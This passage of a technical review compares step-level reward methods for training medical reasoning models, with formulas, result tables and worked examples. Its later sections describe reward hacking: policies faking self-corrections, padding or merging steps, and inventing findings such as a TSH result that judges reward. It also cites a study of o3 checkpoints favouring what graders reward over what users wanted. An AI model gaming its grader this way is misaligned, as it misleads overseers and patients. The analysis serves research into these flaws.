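PROSE used the scores of a trained PRM as its reward. MRPO (June 2026) and FaithMed (July 2026) instead use a general language model to judge each step while the policy trains. MRPO trains models that answer questions about medical images, and FaithMed trains models that search the medical literature before they answer. Both methods improve accuracy, but the policy may also learn to write whatever its judge approves.

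### Errors that begin with the first look at the image

*Breaking Failure Cascades*, the paper that presents MRPO, comes from a group led by researchers at Korea University and shares two authors with Med-PRM. The team first studied where reasoning about medical images goes wrong. They had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer open-ended questions about X-rays, scans and pathology images, and used GPT-5-mini to mark every sentence of the models' reasoning traces as valid or invalid.

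The team then computed two numbers for each trace. The first failure point is the position of the first invalid step divided by the number of steps. The failure accumulation rate is the share of later steps that are also invalid. If steps 2, 3 and 5 of a five-step trace are invalid, the first failure point is 2/5 = 0.4 and the accumulation rate is 2/3.

Traces that failed at an earlier step more often ended in a wrong answer. Among traces with wrong answers, an early failure also led to more invalid steps afterwards. The team calls this a failure cascade. In one example, a model mistakes the cut surface of a liver for spongy lung tissue. It then takes pale nodules for air sacs and a cavity for an airway, and answers "lung". The team also read 300 failed traces by hand. Usually, early errors concerned the organ or the type of image, middle errors involved a misread structure or a missed lesion,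 and late errors affected only the final wording.

This evidence is a correlation, and a difficult image could cause both an early error and a wrong answer. The judge also knew the correct answer and marked steps partly by whether they helped reach it, so traces with wrong answers contain steps marked invalid almost by definition. Correcting the first bad step and letting the model continue would test more directly whether that step causes the later ones to fail.

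### What counts as a valid step

During training, GPT-5-mini receives the image, the question, the correct answer, a reference explanation and the policy's trace. It applies two criteria to each sentence:

- Gold alignment: the step agrees with the reference explanation, including the location and side of the body.
- Answer contribution: the step names the correct answer or a finding needed to reach it.

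A step is valid if it meets either criterion. The second allows for sound reasoning that differs from the reference. Empty remarks and repetitions meet neither.

The second criterion could also let fabrications through. The invented TSH result in the thyroid trace is a finding that points to hypothyroidism, so a judge following these instructions might well accept it. Neither criterion directly requires the finding to be present in the patient or the image. The reference explanations may not always help either. The paper describes them as expert-annotated, but some describe what the image "likely shows", as if the writer had not looked at it.

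The total reward for a trace of $K$ steps has three parts:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_{\text{step}}(k) + R_{\text{length}}$$

$R_{\text{step}}$ is 1 for a valid step and 0 for an invalid one. $R_{\text{length}}$ is 0 for traces of 4 to 10 steps and increasingly negative outside that range. The answer reward compares the policy's answer with the reference answer:

$$R_{\text{answer}} = 0.25\,(\text{ROUGE-1} + \text{BLEU-1}) + 0.5\,\text{BERTScore}$$

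ROUGE-1 and BLEU-1 count shared words, and BERTScore compares meaning; each has a maximum of 1. MRPO treats an answer as correct if this reward exceeds 0.6, which can misjudge short medical answers. A correct answer that shares no word with the reference, such as "renal" for "kidney", earns at most 0.5 and always counts as wrong. If the reference is "right lung", the wrong answer "left lung" earns 0.25 for the shared word and counts as correct if its BERTScore is above 0.7.

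### A larger penalty for earlier errors

MRPO keeps GRPO's single advantage $A$ for every token of a trace with a correct answer. If the answer counts as wrong, the tokens of step $k$ instead receive

$$\hat{A}_k = \begin{cases} -\,e^{\,1-\frac{k-1}{K-1}}\;|A| & \text{if the step is invalid} \\[4pt] +\,|A| & \text{if the step is valid} \end{cases}$$

The multiplier falls from 2.72 at the first step to 1 at the last. Suppose that a four-step version of the liver trace has an advantage of −0.80:

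| Step | Verdict | Advantage in GRPO | Advantage in MRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The cut surface is spongy, like lung tissue | Invalid | −0.80 | −2.72 × 0.80 = −2.17 |
| 2. The pale nodules are air sacs | Invalid | −0.80 | −1.95 × 0.80 = −1.56 |
| 3. The specimen is a deep reddish-brown | Valid | −0.80 | +0.80 |
| 4. The image shows a lung | Invalid | −0.80 | −1.00 × 0.80 = −0.80 |

MRPO encourages the accurate description in step 3, which GRPO discourages, and puts most of the penalty on the misreading that started the trouble.

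When a trace has a correct answer, an invalid step lowers the average in the total reward, but MRPO doesn't penalize that step separately. Reshaping the advantages of all traces reduced average accuracy by 1.2 points for one model and 1.8 for another, so excluding traces with correct answers makes sense for accuracy. However, a fabricated finding in a trace with the right diagnosis gets no penalty of its own, even if the judge flags it.

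### Small gains over GRPO

The team trained four models on 13,381 questions and tested them on eight image collections, five of which had no questions in the training set. The table gives average accuracy, with GPT-5-mini grading the answers.

| Policy model | Untrained | GRPO | MRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.36% | 26.06% | 26.79% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 26.83% | 28.69% | 29.09% |
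| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 27.64% | 29.74% | 30.48% |
| InternVL3-8B | 28.07% | 30.84% | 31.94% |

MRPO leads GRPO by 0.4 to 1.1 points. The GRPO runs also used the judge's step verdicts, averaged into the reward for the whole trace, so this lead reflects only the effect of the reshaping. The paper has no run rewarded for answers alone, so there is no baseline for measuring what the step verdicts add overall.

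The eight tests contain 11,136 questions. On the three collections that supplied training questions, exactly one of MRPO and GRPO was right for about 13% of predictions. If that rate holds across all eight tests, the standard error of a difference between them is about 0.34 points. The smallest of the four gains could then easily be due to chance, though the largest probably isn't, and all four being positive is some evidence of a real improvement. But the team trained each configuration only once, so nobody knows how much another run would change these figures.

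Penalties that fell to zero by the last step did better than equal penalties for every invalid step, which supports weighting early errors more. But in the two models tested, both kinds did worse than GRPO without reshaping, and only the exponential penalty did better. The exponential penalty is both larger and steeper, so comparing it with an equal penalty of the same average size would help separate the effects of size and steepness.

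MRPO had a clearer effect on where traces fail than on accuracy. The table gives the share of first failures that fell in the first 40% of the trace, according to three judges.

| Judge after training | Untrained | GRPO | MRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini (also the training judge) | 58.6% | 21.6% | 13.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.8% | 23.3% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.3% | 24.1% | 19.4% |

MRPO's lead over GRPO is 8.2 points with GPT-5-mini, the judge it trained against, but 6.6 and 4.7 points with the other two judges. The lead holds with all three, though part of it seems specific to GPT-5-mini. A model can also easily postpone a failure by first naming the type of image, because the judge's instructions count that step as valid if it is correct. All three MRPO traces in the paper's case studies open this way. A sentence like "The image is an axial CT scan" is true, but it doesn't show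 that the model has understood the scan.

### Four judges for the same training

The team repeated training for two policies with three other judges. MedGemma-27B is a medical model that reads images, Qwen3-VL-30B is a general-purpose model that also reads images, and Med-PRM reads only text. The table gives average accuracy after MRPO training.

| Judge during training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct |
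|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 23.36% | 26.83% |
| Med-PRM | 23.16% | 24.34% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 25.75% | 28.06% |
| MedGemma-27B | 25.49% | 28.26% |
| GPT-5-mini | 26.79% | 29.09% |

The choice of judge affected the results more than MRPO's reshaping did. Plain GRPO with GPT-5-mini as the judge reached 26.06% and 28.69%, higher than MRPO with any of the other judges. The medical model had no consistent advantage over the general one.

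Training with Med-PRM left both policies scoring below their untrained versions, Qwen3-VL by 2.5 points. *Breaking Failure Cascades* attributes this to Med-PRM not seeing the image. In the liver trace, spongy tissue, air sacs and an airway all fit a lung, so the trace is coherent and medically plausible to a reader without the photograph. A text-only judge would therefore tend to reward the cascades that MRPO is meant to prevent.

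The missing image may be only part of the explanation, because Med-PRM also lacked the correct answer and the reference explanation, and GPT-5-mini had both. Removing only the image from GPT-5-mini's input would show how much the image contributes. GPT-5-mini may also have a slight advantage in this comparison because it graded the final answers too. PROSE got good results on text questions with the same Med-PRM as a reward, so it can be useful for training.

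### Five parts of evidence-based practice

In *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the judge applies a fixed list of criteria for good use of evidence, without a reference explanation for each question. The structure comes from evidence-based medicine, which teaches doctors to combine research findings with the patient's circumstances.

FaithMed's policy works in turns. In each turn it writes some reasoning, then either gives its answer or searches a collection of research abstracts, textbooks, guidelines and other references. It cites the passages it uses. Each turn counts as one step, so these steps are much larger than MRPO's sentences. The traces that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for the project averaged fewer than two steps each.

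| Part | Which steps it applies to | One of its three criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | The first step | Narrows the problem to a precise question |
| Acquire | Every step that searches | Names a gap in knowledge and searches for what would fill it |
| Appraise | Every step after a search that found something | Represents the cited passages accurately |
| Apply | Every step after a search that found something | Checks that a passage fits this patient |
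| Assess | The step that answers | Tests and rejects a tempting wrong diagnosis |

One step can fall under several parts. If the policy first searches for how to investigate a suspected underactive thyroid and then answers, the judge scores the search on Ask and Acquire, and the answer on Appraise, Apply and Assess.

Clinicians helped design the initial criteria, which the team broke into 26 yes-or-no checks. A language model then scored 300 of DeepSeek-R1's traces on all 26. The team merged checks whose results correlated above 0.70, rewrote those that were inapplicable in more than 80% of cases, and removed those that DeepSeek-R1 passed more than 95% or less than 5% of the time. After three rounds, 15 checks remained, and a medical expert made the final edits.

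This procedure keeps checks that distinguish one trace from another, which is useful for training. But it removes checks that DeepSeek-R1 almost never passes, and some of these may describe important things that language models fail to do. The policy then can't learn to do those things from the reward.

### Comparing steps that started from the same place

FaithMed groups steps by their starting point, because a search made before any evidence is available is hard to compare with an answer based on three passages. All first steps for the same question form one group. Later steps are grouped together if the passages retrieved just before them are nearly the same text. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scores each step yes or no on each check. The policy learns from how these scores compare with the group's average on the same check, so easy checks don't dominate.

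The advantage of step $k$ adds this comparison to the usual one for the final answer:

$$A_k = A^{\text{outcome}} + 0.05\,A_k^{\text{process}}$$

The process term is very small compared with the outcome term. Suppose four of eight traces for the thyroid patient reach the right diagnosis, so the outcome advantages are +1 and −1. A first step that scores two standard deviations above its group gets a total advantage of +1.10 in a correct trace and −0.90 in a wrong one. A first step that scores two standard deviations below gets +0.90 in a correct trace and −1.10 in a wrong one. Training would therefore still strongly reinforce an answer that relies on an invented TSH result if the diagnosis was right, even if the judge gave the step containing that result a low score.

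The process term matters most when all eight traces are right or all eight are wrong, because the outcome advantage is then 0 for every trace and only that term remains. This may help explain how such a small weight could have a large effect, although the paper doesn't test this.

### FaithMed's gains

Zhang, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of medical questions. In half the runs, the policy first learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's successful traces.

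| Reward | 1.7B | 4B | 1.7B after imitation | 4B after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 38.6% | 52.5% | 41.0% | 54.2% |
| Final answer only | 41.0% | 56.5% | 46.0% | 57.4% |
| Final answer and one process score per trace | 41.5% | 56.8% | 43.8% | 57.1% |
| Final answer and a process score per step | 47.8% | 61.2% | 47.1% | 59.5% |

Without the imitation stage, FaithMed beat prompted search by about 9 points on average and outcome-only training by 5.8. (The paper's introduction gives the second gain as 10.8 points, which doesn't match its table.) After imitation, the lead over outcome-only training shrank to 1.1 and 2.1 points. The model seems to learn some of the same things from step rewards as from good examples.

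Giving the whole trace one process score barely helped. With a single score, a well-chosen search loses credit if the policy later misreads the results. Scoring each step separately avoids this. Both versions used the same criteria, so the comparison is good evidence for step-level scoring.

More than half of the 4B model's lead over outcome-only training comes from one test, medical calculations, where accuracy rose from 39.0% to 56.5%. The team kept three of the seven test sets out of training. The 4B model gained about 6 points on two of these and lost 2.6 on the third, while the 1.7B model gained on all three.

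The process scores rose too. These are the shares of applicable checks that the 4B model passed:

| Part | Untrained | FaithMed | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 87.0% | 90.4% | 94.7% |
| Acquire | 30.2% | 53.9% | 52.7% |
| Appraise | 26.1% | 48.5% | 48.5% |
| Apply | 23.3% | 41.4% | 46.2% |
| Assess | 9.0% | 19.1% | 14.6% |

The average gain across both model sizes was 15.5 points, but the trained model still failed about half of the checks on using evidence and four fifths of those on reviewing its conclusion.

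### Writing what the judge approves

A policy can raise a judge's score by reasoning better or by writing in a way the judge overrates. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this as a sum:

$$\text{judge's score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

Noise in a judge's scores changes from one trace to the next and largely averages out, but training can exploit a bias that consistently favours one kind of text. Suppose the judge scores a plainly worded step of true quality 0.8 without bias, but adds 0.3 to a more confidently worded step of true quality 0.6. The scores are then 0.8 and 0.9, so training favours the weaker step.

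Several of FaithMed's checks require particular kinds of sentence, which a policy can write without doing the reasoning they describe. One check requires a visible self-correction, in which the model names a tempting diagnosis, finds the clue against it and rejects it. A policy that immediately recognises hypothyroidism fails this check, but it could pass by first writing "I initially thought this was depression", whether or not it had considered depression. Other checks require at least one trade-off and, when the evidence is weak, an explicit hedge. MRPO's judge has nearly the opposite instructions on hedging and scores "cannot determine" as 0. Each policy can therefore earn more reward by adopting the tone that its own judge scores highly.

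A policy can also raise its reward by changing the number of steps. In mathematics, Rahman and colleagues found that policies split simple operations into many small steps when the reward included the share of correct steps. Under a different formula, the policies put the whole solution into a single step. In the MRPO experiments, when each invalid step carried a fixed penalty regardless of its position, the policy shortened its traces to 1.4 steps on average, which left fewer steps to penalize. MRPO's length reward discourages such extremes, but between 4 and 10 steps, extra easy steps can still raise the average, as they can with PROSE's mean reward.

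The most relevant experiment in medicine scored whole answers against checklists. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy separately with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. As the policy improved, the training judge marked additional criteria as met, and three frontier models checked those decisions. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

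Training with a stronger judge didn't fully solve the problem. When the three frontier models graded answers with the checklist, they preferred the policy trained with the stronger judge to the untrained one on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without the checklist, they preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that 90% of the checklist weight rewarded including something, and little of it penalised false or unnecessary statements. Most of FaithMed's checks also reward including something. One tests whether claims match the cited passages, but none directly tests whether every stated finding appears in the patient's case.

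More general evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which found that later training checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 were more likely than earlier ones to choose what they believed their grader rewarded over what users or developers wanted.

The two medical papers made different checks against this risk:

| Check | MRPO | FaithMed |
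|---|---|---|
| A second judge | GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash, from the same family as the training judge |
| People scoring steps | One medical student, 355 steps | Clinicians annotated selected examples |
| Tasks outside the training data | Five image collections | Three question sets |
| Comparison with an answer-only reward | None | Yes |
| Repeated training runs | None | None reported |

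The accuracy gains hold up fairly well. FaithMed's tests have answer keys, so a policy can't raise its score by writing answers that a judge happens to favor. MRPO's open-ended answers need a judge. But for the three policies with complete figures, MRPO still led GRPO by 0.3 to 0.7 points when GPT-5.4 graded the answers and by 0.7 to 1.2 points when Claude did.

The claim that the reasoning itself improved has less support. The medical student agreed with GPT-5-mini on 84.8% of steps (kappa 0.71), but those steps apparently came from an untrained policy, and a judge can be less reliable on text from a policy trained to satisfy it. FaithMed's two Gemini judges agreed on 80% of verdicts (kappa 0.52). Their average scores were almost identical, but both judges come from the same developer and may share preferences. The clinicians' examples illustrate the criteria but can't measure an improvement,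 because the team picked good responses from FaithMed and poor ones from the baseline.

Neither paper tracked how the gap between the judges' scores changed during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 updates by scoring the same answers with the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. If one judge is just more generous, the gap stays constant, but a growing gap suggests that the policy is learning the training judge's preferences. It would be better still if physicians compared traces from before and after training without knowing which were which, since two language models can be wrong about medicine in the same way.

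Rewarding the written reasoning may also make it a less reliable record of how the model reached its answer, because training then favors whatever text scores well.

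## MedCEG, C-MIG and Intern-Med, which credit steps without a trained process reward model

MRPO and FaithMed use a language model to evaluate each step. MedCEG, C-MIG and Intern-Med instead compare a trace with a reference fixed before training. MedCEG's reference is a graph of the important evidence, C-MIG's is the correct diagnosis, and Intern-Med's is a checklist of intermediate conclusions. None of the three trains a PRM, but all run a second language model while the policy trains. Intern-Med credits each step separately, while MedCEG and C-MIG combine their step measurements into one reward for the whole trace.

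### A graph of the critical evidence

*MedCEG* (Mu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) built reference graphs for about 10,000 clinical cases that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in fewer than half of 16 attempts. For each case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an explanation that reached the right answer. To turn each explanation into a graph, *MedCEG* used the same two-out-of-three vote among language models as MedPRMBench. Each link in a graph is a triplet, such as "weight gain, suggests, slowed metabolism".

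The resulting graph contains more than is needed to reach the answer. To trim it, GPT-OSS-120B picks the node closest in meaning to the correct answer, and a program works backwards from that node, keeping every link that leads to it. The program then deletes shortcuts. If weight gain leads to slowed metabolism and slowed metabolism leads to hypothyroidism, it removes any direct link from weight gain to hypothyroidism.

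Agreement among the three models confirms that a triplet is in Gemini's explanation, but the triplet may still be medically wrong. The explanations are also incomplete. In 1,000 cases with a published source, they contained 82% of the source's key evidence, according to GPT-OSS-120B.

During training, GPT-OSS-120B converts each of the policy's traces into a graph as well, and a program compares it with the reference graph $G^*$ in three ways:

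- Node coverage is the average, over the concepts in $G^*$, of the similarity between each concept and its closest match in the trace.
- Structural correctness is the share of the triplets in $G^*$ that also appear in the trace.
- Chain completeness is the share of the triplets in $G^*$ that appear in the trace and belong to its largest connected group.

The reasoning score is a weighted sum, which then counts for 30% of the total reward:

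$$R_{\text{reason}} = 0.5\,R_{\text{node}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{struct}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{chain}}, \qquad R = 0.6\,R_{\text{answer}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{reason}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{format}}$$

A reference graph for the thyroid patient might have five concepts and four links:

1. Weight gain → slowed metabolism
2. Feeling cold → slowed metabolism
3. Slowed metabolism → too little thyroid hormone
4. Too little thyroid hormone → hypothyroidism

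Four traces that all reach the right diagnosis would score as follows:

| Trace | Nodes | Structure | Chain | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes all four links | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Names every concept but leaves out link 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Goes straight from weight gain and feeling cold to hypothyroidism | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Makes all four links and adds an invented TSH result | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

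Without link 3, the trace splits into a group of two links and a single link, so chain completeness falls to 2/4. Node coverage in the third trace is 0.84 if each of the two missing concepts has a similarity of 0.6 to something the trace mentions.

Like the coverage score in MedThink-Bench, all three measures ignore extra statements. This is a gap in the design, because the invented TSH result in the last row does not lower any of the scores. Mu and colleagues write that structural correctness penalises false links between correct concepts, but it does so only if the false link replaces the right one.

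### What the graph reward added

The policy, Llama 3.1 8B, first learned to imitate explanations that GPT-OSS-120B had rewritten to follow the evidence graphs. It was then trained by reinforcement learning with GRPO and the graph reward.

| Stage | MedQA | MedCaseReasoning (open-ended) | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.59% | 16.83% | 47.21% |
| After imitation | 71.96% | 28.65% | 57.58% |
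| After reinforcement learning | 75.41% | 31.55% | 60.69% |

Imitation accounts for about three quarters of the gain, and reinforcement learning adds 3.1 points. Most of those 3.1 points seem to come from the graph, because Mu and colleagues report that training on the final answer alone barely improved on the imitation stage. Leaving out chain completeness did the most damage of the three measures, lowering accuracy by 1.97 points on the tests related to the training data and by 1.31 on the others. (The averages in the last column are recalculated from the individual scores. For the three tests related to the training data, the paper prints an average of 58.59%, but its own columns give 56.87%.)

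AlphaMed, a model of the same size that another group trained on final answers only, also scored 75.41% on MedQA. AlphaMed scored higher than MedCEG on one of the other tests but produced no valid output on the open-ended cases. The two models were trained on different data, so the comparison is weak evidence about the rewards.

Three language models also rated the reasoning in 2,000 correct answers from each system on five criteria worth up to 2 points each. MedCEG averaged 8.64 out of 10, and the next best model, MedReason, averaged 7.89. One criterion is faithfulness to the case, and the instructions give an invented troponin result as an example that should score 0. These ratings are therefore a better test for fabrication than the GPT-4o ratings of MedS3, which had no such criterion. Human experts also scored 500 of the answers, and 73.6% of the automatic scores were within half a point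 of theirs.

Some of the ratings may reflect the order in which a response presents its reasoning. In one published case, an expert gave AlphaMed 0 for logical coherence because it named a rare skin disease in its third step, before discussing the biopsy. AlphaMed then compared all four options with the findings. A policy trained on text that moves from evidence to conclusion will do well on this criterion, whether or not it reasons better.

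### Credit for making the right diagnosis more likely

*C-MIG* (Miao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy to search a medical library before giving a diagnosis. In each of up to three rounds, the policy writes a search query, receives three documents and summarises what matters in them. C-MIG bases the reward on how much more likely the correct diagnosis becomes, whereas earlier methods rewarded a search only if the documents named the correct disease.

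A frozen language model, Qwen2.5-3B, supplies the probabilities. For a correct diagnosis $a$ of $L$ tokens, a question $q$ and a summary $s$, the gain is

$$\Delta(s) = \ell(a \mid q, s) - \ell(a \mid q), \qquad \ell(a \mid c) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l \mid c, a_{<l})$$

Averaging over tokens keeps long disease names from scoring lower just because they are long. Suppose that the frozen model gives "hypothyroidism" a probability of 0.20 from the question alone:

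| Summary | Probability afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Weight gain, a slow pulse and late reflexes suggest an underactive thyroid | 0.60 | ln(0.60/0.20) = +1.10 |
| Tiredness and weight gain are common in depression | 0.10 | ln(0.10/0.20) = −0.69 |
| TSH is 14 mIU/L, which confirms an underactive thyroid | 0.90 | ln(0.90/0.20) = +1.50 |

The summary with the invented result has the largest gain. It also keeps the sound summary from being rewarded, because C-MIG gives a reward of 0.1 only for gains at or above the median of the positive gains in the batch. If these three summaries were the whole batch, the median would be 1.30 and only the fabricated summary would receive a reward.

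Like a rollout label, the gain measures how useful a text is for reaching a known answer, not whether the text is valid. It takes far less compute than a rollout label because it needs no sampled continuations. A summary can also raise the answer's probability by naming the disease. In the paper's main case study, the summary states that the symptoms are consistent with the correct diagnosis, allergic rhinitis. Any language model would then assign those words a higher probability, regardless of the evidence for them.

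Usefulness still captures medical relationships that word matching misses. In one case, a man had blood in his stool and the correct diagnosis was anaemia. Chronic bleeding from the gut is a common cause of anaemia, and the policy found a document about testing stool for hidden blood. The document did not name anaemia, so the older reward would have been 0. The document's gain was 2.97, meaning the typical probability of each token of the diagnosis rose about 19-fold.

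The reward for searching uses a more complicated formula. It compares the gain from each round's documents with the gain from the round before:

$$\Delta_k = \ell(a \mid q, D_k) - \ell(a \mid q, D_{k-1}), \qquad R_{\text{doc}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=2}^{N} \max\big(0, \tanh(\Delta_k - \Delta_{k-1})\big)$$

Here $D_k$ are the documents from round $k$, and $N$ is the number of rounds. The reward is 0 if the policy searches only once or if the first search doesn't help. The reward can also penalise a good first search. If the probability of the right diagnosis goes from 0.20 to 0.40 and then to 0.60, the gains are 0.69 and 0.41. The second search helped less than the first, so the reward is 0. If a poor first search raises the probability from 0.20 to only 0.25 and the second raises it to 0.60, the gains are 0.22 and 0.88 and the reward is 0.29. Requiring the first search to help stops a policy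 from wasting that search completely, but the policy could still earn more by making it weak.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar diseases

Miao and colleagues trained on about 9,000 synthetic patients from DDXPlus and tested on DDXPlus and three other sets, with no answer options. The score is the average of exact matches with the correct name and a measure of closeness in ICD-10, the international classification of diseases. These results are for Qwen2.5-7B, except in the last row:

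| Training | DDXPlus | MedQA | MedXpertQA | Urology cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.39 | 1.45 | 1.62 | 0.38 | 1.96 |
| Final answer only | 57.12 | 15.90 | 4.87 | 15.45 | 23.33 |
| Reward if the documents name the disease | 58.92 | 15.35 | 10.04 | 18.39 | 25.67 |
| C-MIG | 62.97 | 15.70 | 10.46 | 19.43 | 27.14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, not trained for the task | 32.52 | 24.60 | 23.80 | 17.01 | 24.48 |

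C-MIG scores 3.8 points higher on average than the answer-only policy. It also has the highest average of the trained policies with two other base models. It beats the policy rewarded for naming the disease by 4.05 points on DDXPlus, but by an average of only 0.60 on the other three sets. Those sets have between 200 and 505 questions each, so a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

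In the paper, the 7-billion-parameter policy beats DeepSeek-V4-Pro overall, but only because of its results on DDXPlus, which covers only about 50 diseases, all seen in training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is far ahead on the exam-based sets, MedQA and MedXpertQA.

The choice of frozen model made little difference. A smaller policy averaged 24.72 with a 3-billion-parameter scorer, 25.17 with a general 32-billion-parameter one and 25.16 with a medical one of the same size. It averaged only 21.26 when the scores came from the policy itself and so changed as it trained. Miao and colleagues conclude that the scorer needs no medical expertise, which makes sense because it is given the right answer and only estimates how well a text predicts it.

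C-MIG adds up the rewards for the diagnosis, format, searches and summaries, and GRPO gives every token the same advantage. The team also tried crediting each search separately. This lowered the average by 1.28 points with the 3-billion-parameter policy, and with the larger one the average fell to 2.43, barely above the untrained model. The team attributes this to noise in the gains of single rounds, but the larger policy's collapse may also mean that its training run failed for some other reason. Crediting parts of a trace by answer probability can work in principle, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a general method, GRPO-VPS, that does so at each segment boundary.

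Scoring the gains added 3.4% to the time of each training step. Total training time grew by 30%, from 3.71 to 4.84 hours, mostly because the policy learned to write longer traces with more searches.

### A checklist for each question

*Intern-Med* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, Shanghai AI Laboratory, November 2026) gives each step separate credit, using an algorithm called MedState-GPO. Each training question has a checklist of conclusions that a sound solution should reach, such as essential evidence, necessary alternatives and the final decision. The policy has already learned to write clearly separated steps. After each step, a judge model identifies which checklist items the trace has explicitly and correctly established so far.

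The state $s_t$ is the set of items established by the end of step $t$. It can only grow, so later text cannot cancel an item. The weight of a step depends on the number of new items, $\Delta_t$:

$$\Delta_t = |s_t| - |s_{t-1}|, \qquad w_t = 1 + \alpha\,\Delta_t$$

The algorithm then rescales the weights so that the average over the tokens of a trace is 1. This gives $\tilde{w}_t$. Multiplying by the usual GRPO advantage $A$ of the whole trace, which depends only on the final answer, gives the advantage of the step:

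$$A_t = \tilde{w}_t\,A$$

A checklist for the thyroid patient might contain four items: the findings suggest a slowed metabolism, the late reflexes point to the thyroid, depression would not explain the reflexes, and the diagnosis is hypothyroidism. Suppose that the trace has four steps of equal length, that $\alpha$ is 0.5, and that half of the sampled traces are correct, so that a correct trace has an advantage of +1:

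| Step | New items | Weight | Rescaled weight | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the patient's complaints | 0 | 1.0 | 0.67 | +0.67 |
| 2. Interprets the weight gain, pulse and reflexes | 2 | 2.0 | 1.33 | +1.33 |
| 3. Rules out depression | 1 | 1.5 | 1.00 | +1.00 |
| 4. Diagnoses hypothyroidism | 1 | 1.5 | 1.00 | +1.00 |

Step 2 contributes most to the solution and receives the most credit, while step 1 receives half as much.

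Rescaling also makes the checklist hard to exploit. Unlike with MedCEG's graph, a policy can't raise its reward by mentioning more items, because a trace that covers every item has the same average weight as one that covers none. As in FaithMed, though, a step with an invented TSH result gets a positive advantage if the diagnosis is right.

### Failed answers and the steps that made progress

Now suppose that the first three steps are the same, word for word, but step 4 gives anaemia as the diagnosis. The whole trace has an advantage of −1. The weights are 1.0, 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0, and dividing by their average of 1.375 gives:

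| Step | In the correct trace | In the failed trace | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the complaints | +0.67 | −0.73 | −0.06 |
| 2. Interprets the findings | +1.33 | −1.45 | −0.12 |
| 3. Rules out depression | +1.00 | −1.09 | −0.09 |
| 4. Gives the diagnosis | +1.00 | −0.73 | Different text |

In the failed trace, the best step receives the largest penalty. The only mistake, the wrong diagnosis, receives the smallest penalty, the same as a harmless restatement. Yang and colleagues write that in failed answers the size of the negative update also grows with a step's contribution to progress, but they do not discuss whether this is desirable.

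In the last column, the sums for the identical steps are slightly negative with MedState-GPO. With ordinary GRPO, these steps would get +1 and −1, which cancel. The sums are negative because the failed trace establishes fewer items in total, so rescaling leaves a larger weight on each of its steps that made progress.

This is less harmful when good steps are more common in correct traces than in failed ones. If step 2 appears in all four correct traces in a group of eight but in only two of the failed ones, its sum is 4 × 1.33 − 2 × 1.45 = +2.42. GRPO would give it +2, so the weighting gives this good step more credit. The weighting is more harmful when sound reasoning is equally common in right and wrong answers, or when the right answers were lucky guesses that skipped it. Hard multiple-choice questions are likely to produce both situations.

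Experiments in mathematics suggest that penalising failed answers can hinder a model from learning correct ones. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, gave small models a single GRPO update on one question at a time and measured the change in the probability of the correct answers. For some questions, it barely rose or even fell. Many of the failed answers to those questions were nearly right, and penalising them also lowered the probability of similar wording in the correct answers.

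Deng and colleagues then reduced the penalty on the parts of failed answers that most resembled correct ones. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 0.8 to 2.4 points higher than with ordinary GRPO. Removing all penalties for failed answers lowered average accuracy by 1.3 points, so some penalty is useful. MedState-GPO instead increases the penalty on the steps that a correct answer would share. The evidence comes from mathematics and from models with at most 3 billion parameters, but it suggests that MedState-GPO's rule for failed answers is a defect.

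Other researchers have treated the same situation as a problem to fix. *InT* (2026) observes that failed answers may contain many correct steps before the first mistake. *TAPO* (2026) calls it "credit misassignment" when a useful search in a failed attempt gets the same penalty as a useless one, and transfers credit to the useful search from similar searches in successful attempts. According to *Know When to Stop* (2026), the VPPO method uses a PRM to find the first error, then rewards the steps before it and penalises the rest. In medicine, MRPO already gives valid steps in failed answers a positive advantage.

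Intern-Med could make a similar change without a PRM by using the checklist weights only in traces with a positive advantage, or by lowering the penalty on steps that establish an item. Its one safeguard resets all weights to 1 when none of the sampled answers is correct. This doesn't address the problem, and if the reward is simply right or wrong, it has no effect, because every advantage in such a group is already 0.

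### Intern-Med's gains and their possible causes

Intern-Med started from InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview*, a general scientific model that InternLM offers in a version with 35 billion parameters.

| Model | MedBench | Average of six other medical tests |
|---|---|---|
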